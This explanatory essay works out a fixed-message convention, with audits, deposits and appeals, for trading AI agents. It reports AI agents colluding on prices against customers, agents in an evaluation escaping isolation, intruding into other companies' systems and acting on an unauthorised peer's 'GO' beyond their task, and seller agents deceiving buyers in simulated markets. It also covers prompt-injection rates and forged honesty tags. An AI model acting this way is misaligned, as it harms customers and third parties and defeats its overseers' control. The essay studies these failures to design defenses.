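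Rules can also conflict. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a shared rule set in which each rule has a name, some guidance in ordinary language and a priority level. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority. AI judges have no such ranking when nobody has told them how to weigh conflicting criteria. But agents can still disagree about whether a rule applies, because the guidance is ordinary prose.

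### Messages that only some parties can read

Agents that keep to a convention perfectly may still harm people outside it. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and tried to maximize its own profit. In the standard theory of a single round, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

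When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still colluded, using the public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

A short calculation shows why visible prices can be enough. Suppose the product costs each of *n* sellers $10, customers will pay up to $15, and sellers at the same price share the customers equally. At $15, each seller earns 5/*n* dollars per customer in the market. A seller that undercuts by a cent earns almost the full $5, but only until the others see it and drop their prices to cost. If another round always follows with probability *δ*, holding the price pays when

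(5/*n*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 5, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

*δ* must be at least 67% with three sellers and 87.5% with eight. Repeated dealings keep this arrangement stable, just as they can keep a regular supplier honest, but this arrangement comes at the customers' expense.

Fierce competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price, so matching prices don't prove collusion. The difference is that under collusion the price stays well above cost. Copies of one model may also need very little communication to act alike. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name.

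A convention needs to specify who may read the messages and their definitions, as well as what the messages mean. For example, a price on a public board is a low-information message that any customer can read, but customers can't see the implied promise to match it. Two suppliers' agents could rig a tender with one-bit messages by telling each other BID or NO BID before each order. The messages would be unambiguous to both suppliers, but the buyer would never see them.

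Bare numbers might also serve as a code. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four standard games about cooperation. In some conditions, the researchers told the agents to communicate by sending exactly ten numbers per round, but assigned the numbers no meaning. In others, the agents produced ten numbers for no stated purpose, or software inserted random ones.

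Buscemi and colleagues measured how evenly the agents used different numbers, on a scale from 0 (only one number used) to 1 (all used equally often). In single-round games, ordinary decimal numbers scored between 0.39 and 0.54 when the agents meant them as messages, and about 0.96 when they didn't. In one game the number 5 made up 65% of everything sent, and 83% when the same pair played ten rounds. The most common numbers often matched entries in the games' payoff tables, but the researchers could not work out how the agents were using them.

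This is weaker evidence of a secret code than it may seem. An agent that sends 5 whatever it plans to do conveys nothing about its plans, and the effects on behaviour were small and mixed. In one single-round game, messages of any kind made no visible difference. Over ten rounds, the pattern of cooperation with decimal messages had a correlation of 0.49 with the pattern under free English text, compared with 0.44 when agents sent no messages. The researchers also told the agents to send numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such a code unprompted.

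Buscemi and colleagues warn that a ban on ordinary language may not stop coordination. This warning is still reasonable, because a fixed vocabulary leaves other things free to vary, such as timing. An agent that can choose which second of an hour to send PASS can convey up to log₂ 3,600, or almost 12, extra bits. A company can prevent this by having ordinary software send the messages at set times.

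### Whose word counts as an instruction

Agents can also treat a short message as authoritative when nobody has given it authority. During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolation, got into other companies' systems and left messages for each other on an improvised board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent paused because its task did not cover what it was about to do. Another agent then posted the word GO and a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived".

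A ban on free text would not have stopped the GO message, because it contained no argument. There needed to be a rule about who could send it. The agent that posted it had no power to authorise anything, but a single word like GO or APPROVED looks like the outcome of a decision.

The agents improvised other procedures too. One asked the group for "team CONSENT or VETO" on a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and received a veto. The veto was useful, but unanimous consent would not have made the plan legitimate, because no member of the group had the authority to approve it. Some agents refused to take part in the intrusion at all.

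Developers' published rules list whose instructions count. The chain of command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* covers instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for Anthropic's models, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Claude should also consider the interests of other parties in a conversation, but they are not principals.

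A supplier's agent that writes to the buyer's agent is on neither list. Its PASS is evidence, and the buyer's instructions make that evidence relevant to payment. "Release payment today" is only information about what the supplier wants. An agent that treats messages as information rather than instructions in these cases can rely on a message from a stranger without having to do what it asks.

The agents in the July incident did not consistently keep to a written convention. OpenAI announced in August that it was building training environments, some to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and others to teach them to stay within their task and permissions even when they meet "persuasive peers". It gave no results for this training, but it reported that, in a test it created after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold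 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

Too much distrust would make failures like those in Anthropic's hidden-profile test more likely, so the training would ideally make agents sceptical of orders from peers while still willing to consider the facts peers share.

Publishing such rules also helps the other side, because a supplier that knows how the buyer's agent ranks instructions can see that giving it orders is pointless. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people see the important rules behind its models' behaviour, at least in its own consumer products.

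### Rules or judgment

Askell and colleagues generally prefer to give Claude good judgment rather than strict rules. Rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, and training a model on a narrow rule may also change its behaviour elsewhere. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs.

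But they accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. They favour rules when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. Payment between agents with opposed interests closely fits the condition about manipulation, and a contract for hospital ceiling brackets also fits the one about severe errors.

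The two approaches lead to different actions in the case of the brittle steel. Suppose the buyer's agent receives PASS but has learned from another source that the brackets will crack in the cold. The acceptance rule requires it to pay. An agent that followed the purpose of the rule would hold the payment and ask a person, which would probably protect its owner but might put the owner in breach of the convention. However, an agent that makes exceptions to serve a rule's purpose is also open to arguments about that purpose, including from a supplier with a failed batch.

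One compromise is to let the agent use its judgment to stop a payment but never to start one. A persuasive supplier then gains little, since no argument can get it paid after a FAIL result. A rival supplier could still gain by raising false doubts about good brackets, so the companies would need to limit how long a payment can be delayed.

### A reserved mark for honest statements

A company's own agent may have reason to doubt the company, because developers routinely test AI systems with invented situations and control most of what a system sees. If a developer needs a system to believe a sincere offer, such as payment for revealing that the system's goals differ from the developer's, the system could reasonably suspect another test.

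Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes an "honesty string", fixed text that a company promises never to use alongside a lie, except in a model's initial training data. The company could still run tests with false information as long as it left the string out. Lukas Finnveden, who made the proposal, also suggests that companies never deceive AI systems about deals of this kind, and that they compensate systems that are harmed by helping the companies.

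The string is a conventional signal that any program could type, so the company's software would remove it from everything outside users send. The string could then reach the model only through an approved route. An impostor might instead try to persuade the model that some other string is the real one. Finnveden proposes training models to trust only the string they learned from the company.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) works this out in more detail, using a pair of tags to mark the start and end of an honest statement. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The filter would also catch near-copies, such as tags with different spacing or capitals, and training would teach models to tell these from the real ones. The company would log every authorised use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a quarterly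 report. Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also help impostors.

Forethought allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in initial training data, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy. A company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model must withstand any input and the tags can't be filtered out. The company must first train that model not to rely on the tags.

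Both proposals are tentative, and neither reports a test with a model. Forethought intends the tags for rare use, so that their absence isn't a sign of lying. But the rarer genuine tags are, the more accurate the filter must be. Suppose a company makes ten genuine tagged statements a year, while outsiders try a million times to slip in a forged one. If the filter misses one attempt in 100,000, ten forgeries get through, and half the tagged statements that reach the model are false. Reducing that share to 1% would require a filter that misses only about one attempt in ten million.

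The filter also doesn't protect against lies by the company itself. No law protects AI systems from fraud, so the tags would have no legal backing, unlike the privacy signal that California enforces with fines. Forethought relies instead on the logs, the public reports, protection for whistleblowers and a trail of public discussion that would be hard to fake.

Finnveden considered using cryptography instead of a secret or filtered string, but no known method lets a language model verify a secret key by itself, so the model would have to rely on outside tools. A model that doubts its developer has little reason to trust tools that the developer controls. A buyer's agent has more reason to trust the software that checks a supplier's signature, because the buyer runs that software and loses money if it is wrong.

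## A worked convention for two trading agents

Software that checks messages for a buyer needs written rules. In the bracket trade, six short clauses cover the ordinary case. All figures in the clauses and the calculations that use them are illustrative. Nobody has tested this exact convention, though researchers have tried parts of it on AI agents.

1. *Messages.* For each batch, the supplier's agent sends PASS or FAIL, the batch number that the buyer issued, the date of the test, and a message number one higher than its last.
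2. *Meaning.* PASS means that in the last 30 days the supplier took 20 brackets from the batch at random, hung 500 kilograms from each for one minute, and saw none break or bend. It also commits the supplier to clause 5. FAIL means that the supplier is not asking for payment.
3. *Credential.* The supplier signs each message with a key that it registered with the buyer in advance and uses only for test results. It can cancel the key by telephone at any hour.
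4. *Audit.* The carrier seals 40 brackets from every batch at loading. After a valid PASS, the buyer's software takes the last two digits of the next number from a public random-number service. If they fall between 00 and 11, an independent laboratory repeats the test on 20 of the sealed brackets and sends both sides the result. Unless a bracket fails, the buyer pays the supplier's registered bank account on day 30.
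5. *Deposit.* Before each PASS, the supplier lodges 500 with an escrow agent, a third party that holds money under fixed instructions. If a bracket fails the audit, the buyer returns the batch unpaid and the deposit goes into a fund for future audits. Otherwise the supplier gets it back on day 30.
6. *Everything else.* Any other message leaves the payment on hold, and the buyer's software replies with the number of the clause it breaks. Free text goes to a named employee and never to the buyer's agent. The employee can delay a payment by five days or approve a batch in writing.

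The buyer's software can apply these clauses without a language model. It runs the five checks on each PASS in order, but the last check, whether the claim is true, gives no result for most batches. The software pays for those batches anyway, because a supplier that lies will lose money on average. The buyer's agent can still choose suppliers and negotiate prices in free text.

### How often to audit

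Suppose 90% of batches are sound. The buyer nets 100 on a sound batch and loses 400 on a weak one. A buyer that accepts everything averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 per batch. If suppliers send PASS only for sound batches, the buyer avoids the weak ones and averages 90.

A supplier with a weak batch earns nothing by sending FAIL. A false PASS gains it 60 if no audit follows and costs it the deposit of 500 if one does. At an audit rate of *a*, honesty pays when

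500*a* ≥ 60(1 − *a*), or *a* ≥ 60 / (60 + 500) ≈ 10.7%.

The deposit takes the place of the injury in the bluffing condition for animals. *BE-CTDE* (2026) describes a scheme in which learning agents stake deposits on their conduct. Its threshold has the same form. It is the largest gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the deposit.

Audits cost 20 each, and the buyer needs them only for PASS messages. At the minimum audit rate, it spends about 2 per batch and nets 88. If it audited every PASS, it would spend 18 and net 72. Clause 4 sets the rate at 12% to leave a small margin, and the supplier then loses 7.2 on average by sending a false PASS.

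| Deposit | Minimum audit rate | Buyer's net per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72 |
| 60 | 50% | 81 |
| 240 | 20% | 86 |
| 500 | 10.7% | 88 |
| 1,140 | 5% | 89 |

If the supplier has no deposit to forfeit, the buyer has to audit every PASS. This is still better than accepting every PASS unaudited, but only if an audit costs less than about 44. The buyer also has to audit more often if the supplier gains more from a false PASS. With a gain of 200 and a deposit of 500, the minimum audit rate would be 29%.

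The audit comes before payment, so a supplier that fails it loses the sale as well as the deposit. If the supplier could keep the 60, the minimum audit rate would be 60/500, or exactly 12%, leaving no margin. Each deposit also backs only one PASS. If a single deposit backed ten and the supplier sent ten false ones at once, it would gain an average of 528 from the batches that escaped an audit and lose an average of 361 from its deposit, so lying would be profitable.

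### Keeping to the audit rate

A buyer that decided case by case whether to audit would be like an animal that probes a rival's signal. It would audit only if more than 5% of PASS messages were false, since 5% of 400 is 20, so suppliers could lie up to that rate. Nearly half of the weak batches would arrive with a PASS, and the buyer would net only 71 per batch.

As with the animals, a larger penalty would only let the buyer audit less often, without reducing the lying. Spengler, at the University of York, describes the dispute behind this result. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the largest penalty with the least detection. George Tsebelis replied that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed from outside, not if an inspector chooses when to look. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a model of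 AI systems that check each other's work.

The remedy is for the inspector to announce and commit to a strategy, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analysed an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the law as long as visits remain. A buyer with a budget of 12 audits per 100 batches would therefore lose its deterrent after the twelfth, because the supplier would know that no audits remained. Clause 4 avoids this by making a separate draw for every batch. The public random number also lets an honest supplier notice if the buyer stops sending drawn batches to the laboratory.

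### What honest suppliers pay

Suppose the laboratory wrongly fails 2% of the sound batches it audits. An honest supplier then loses 0.12 × 0.02 × 500 = 1.20 per PASS on average, plus the profit on any batch the buyer returns. Over 1,000 batches, it would forfeit two or three deposits. If the buyer audited every PASS and kept the deposit at 500, the average loss would be 10 per PASS.

These errors barely weaken the incentive to be honest. A supplier with a weak batch can avoid the audit by sending FAIL, so the errors don't change its choice. If suppliers also choose whether to make sound batches, their incentive depends on how much more often cheats lose the deposit than honest suppliers do, as in *BE-CTDE*. The minimum audit rate then rises only from 10.7% to 10.9%.

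A buyer that kept forfeited deposits would have more reason to audit, but it could also profit from mistakes. Auditing an honest supplier would earn the buyer an average of 10 at a 2% error rate, and more than the audit's cost of 20 if the error rate exceeded 4%. Clause 5 therefore sends forfeited deposits to a fund.

Locking up the deposit costs more than the errors do. At an interest rate of 10% a year, locking up 500 for 30 days costs the supplier 4.1. If suppliers add both costs to their prices, the buyer's net falls from 88 to about 83. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models agents without lasting identities, shows that a larger stake can make cheating more attractive if tying up the money is expensive enough. In this example, the combined cost of audits, errors and interest is lowest with a deposit of about 310 and an audit rate of 16%.

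### Deposits in simulated markets

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of such a deposit. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and the platform set the price at $8 for anything advertised as good. In some markets, buyers relied only on ratings. In others, sellers could also stake $8 on a claim of good quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the stake if it was false.

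False sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers and buyers both earned more. The researchers calculated that sellers who stake their claims earn more by being honest when buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

Each condition had five runs, so the results indicate only the direction of the effect. Staking was optional and buyers bought everything on sale, so a seller that only maximized profit would have left its false claims unstaked and still sold the product. In theory, every seller in the ratings-only market should have cheated all the time, but they cheated far less. AI agents may therefore not switch from lying to honesty at exactly 10.7%.

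The effect of the stakes almost disappeared when the researchers sent sellers messages about a price war. There were 8.0 false sales per run with stakes and 9.8 without. The platform still set the prices, so the pressure came from the text of the messages. Stakes still worked when the messages were about higher platform fees, and there were no false sales.

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, also found that staked claims limited deception by AI sellers in an earlier marketplace experiment with 250 human participants. In Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 sellers diagnosed a buyer's problem and chose a cheap or an expensive treatment. One-off markets mostly broke down even when buyers could verify which treatment they got, but a rule that sellers had to solve the problem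 brought every buyer back. That rule made the worst fraud impossible, whereas a deposit only makes it unprofitable, so the result shows the most that clause 5 could achieve.

### Five ways around the clauses

**A stolen credential.** A thief with the supplier's key can sign a perfect PASS. Clause 3 ends the damage once the supplier notices and cancels the key, and clause 5 limits it before then, because each PASS needs a deposit. The money also goes to the supplier's registered account, so a thief can't collect it with the key alone. A rival could still use the key to send PASS for batches that the supplier knows are weak. The supplier has to answer for every PASS signed before it cancelled the key. This is harsh on a victim of theft, but otherwise any supplier that failed an audit could avoid responsibility by reporting a stolen key.

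In Lei and colleagues' ratings-only markets, 63% of sellers planned to shed a bad record by returning under another identity, and all of them planned to exploit the final rounds. Clause 5 deals with both because the calculation assumes a single batch and no future business. A supplier that takes a new name has to deposit another 500.

Without such a payment, names are free and newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they build up a record, as Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They proved that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation if players sometimes make mistakes. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers at once but shuts out those who can't afford it, and a deposit of 500 would shut out a small workshop in the same way. Friedman and Resnick also propose that an issuer grant each person only one identifier per market, without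 revealing who the person is. For AI agents, the issuer would have to grant one per company, because a company can run thousands of agents.

The buyer can still be cheated if it lowers the deposit for suppliers with good records. If it cut their deposit to 60 and still audited 12% of their batches, they would gain about 46 from each false PASS.

**Batches tuned to the test.** A supplier that knows the test can make brackets that hold a steady weight for a minute but crack under vibration. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked. Under clause 4, the supplier doesn't know which batches the laboratory will test, but it still knows the test method from clause 2.

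The companies could list five tests in clause 2 and have the laboratory run one at random. A supplier that neglected one of the five would then face a 2.4% chance of failing, and the deposit would have to rise to 2,440 to deter it. If the laboratory instead ran all five at 20 each, the deposit could stay at 500, but the buyer's net would fall to about 79. Both versions would miss any weakness that the listed tests don't measure.

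Clause 1 leaves the supplier no room to fit a sales pitch into another field. The buyer issues the batch number, and the message number can only go up by one. The supplier can choose among about 30 test dates, which lets it convey about five bits of information.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measured how reducing outside text to such fixed values affects security and performance. Hidden instructions succeeded in 32% of attacks on a shopping agent, 63% on a scheduling agent and 99% on an agent that fixed software bugs. The restriction reduced all three rates to zero. The first two agents did their jobs as well as before, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0% because bug reports contain details that a fixed list can't hold. A strength test is probably easier to reduce to a few values than a bug report.

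The employee in clause 6 becomes the obvious target for persuasion. The design in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has a similar weakness. When a fixed type can't express an answer, a person sees the source text and the proposed answer, and approves, rejects or edits it. This keeps hidden instructions from reaching the agent without review, but the person can still believe a false story. Requiring a second signature for large batches would help.

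A sound but unusual batch can fail to qualify for PASS. Suppose the last batch of an order contains only 15 brackets. The supplier tests every one and they all hold, but PASS requires a sample of 20, so an honest agent can't send it. Clause 6 lets the supplier explain this to the employee, who can approve the batch, and the companies can add a rule for small batches to the next version. Until then the supplier waits. If the rule rejected 2% of sound batches and nobody approved them afterward, the buyer would lose 1.8 per batch, nearly as much as it spends on audits.

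### An appeal without an argument

A supplier that fails an audit will want to contest it, but a hearing would bring back the persuasion that the clauses exclude. The metals trade has a better model. Buyers and sellers of ore each assay it, meaning they measure its metal content, and they often get different results. In a contract reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts*, the two sides use the average if the results are close. If the gap exceeds a "splitting limit", they try to agree, and if that fails, an independent laboratory, chosen by rotation from several, makes an umpire assay. Under another clause collected by Law Insider, the side whose result was further from the umpire's pays for the test.

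An appeal over brackets can follow the same steps without the attempt to agree:

1. Within five days of the result, the supplier's agent sends APPEAL and the batch number. It gives no reasons.
2. A second laboratory, which both companies named in advance, tests the 20 sealed brackets that remain. It does not know the first result or which side would benefit.
3. If all 20 hold, the supplier gets its deposit back and the buyer pays for the batch. If any fails, the first result stands.
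4. The losing side pays for the second test, and nobody can appeal again.

The carrier has to set the second sample aside at loading, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. Umicore's *Guideline for resolving refining settlement discrepancies* (2024) describes a similar practice for precious metals, with separate samples for the first assay, reserve and an umpire. It also has both sides exchange results at an agreed time, so neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's.

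If the second laboratory also wrongly fails 2% of sound batches, and its mistakes are independent of the first laboratory's, an honest supplier's average loss falls from 1.20 per PASS to about 0.02. But dishonest suppliers can appeal too. If the second laboratory wrongly clears one weak batch in 20, the effective audit rate drops from 12% to 11.4%, which is still enough to deter lying. If it clears one in five, the rate drops to 9.6% and lying becomes profitable again.

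Borderline results need a tolerance because two careful laboratories may disagree about whether a bracket has bent. Dave Murray, of Asahi Refining, warns that metal traders usually negotiate splitting limits with little regard for measurement precision. The companies should instead send trial brackets from the same batch to both laboratories and base the tolerance on how much the results differ.

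The appeal covers only mistakes in the audit. A supplier that thinks the test itself is wrong can propose a change to the next version of the convention, but the change won't apply to a batch that has already failed.

### An experiment

An experiment to test the convention needs four kinds of market: free text alone, free text with audits and deposits, PASS or FAIL alone, and the full convention. Comparing only the first and last would not show whether any improvement came from the fixed messages or from the audits and deposits. If the agents were perfectly rational, buyers would average 50 without audits and deposits and about 88 with them, whichever format suppliers used. Any difference between the second and fourth markets would therefore measure what the fixed format adds for real AI agents.

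Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows one way to measure a stronger agent's advantage. Claude models bargained in free text on behalf of 69 employees over their belongings, in four parallel copies of a market. In two copies, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. People rated the fairness of the deals almost identically with either model, so a bracket experiment should measure money rather than satisfaction.

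The bracket markets could likewise use the same batches in all four versions and randomly assign stronger and weaker models to each side. They would need many pairings because persuasion can differ between pairs of models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) found a persuasion effect of 0.42 for Grok 4.1 on GPT-5.4 Mini, but no effect for GPT-5.4 on Grok 4.1.

Suppliers' instructions should vary too. *BazaarBench* (2026) had AI agents buy and sell in a simulated second-hand market. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than they had claimed. Adversarial instructions raised this to 33.4%. An experiment would need about 270 independent sales in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the 15.4% rate. Sales within one market influence each other, so the real number would be higher.

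Each market should run for many rounds, and suppliers should remember what worked, because a rule that holds at first may fail once they have looked for gaps in it. Testing audit rates of 5%, 12% and 25% would show whether agents respond to the threshold. A few batches should be unusual, such as the 15 brackets or the steel that turns brittle in the cold, to measure what the fixed format loses.

The main outcomes would be the buyer's net gain per batch, the share of weak batches it paid for, the share of sound batches it refused, and the earnings of honest suppliers. If buyers did as well with free text and audits as with the full convention, and handled unusual batches better, the companies should keep the audits and deposits and let their agents write in free text.
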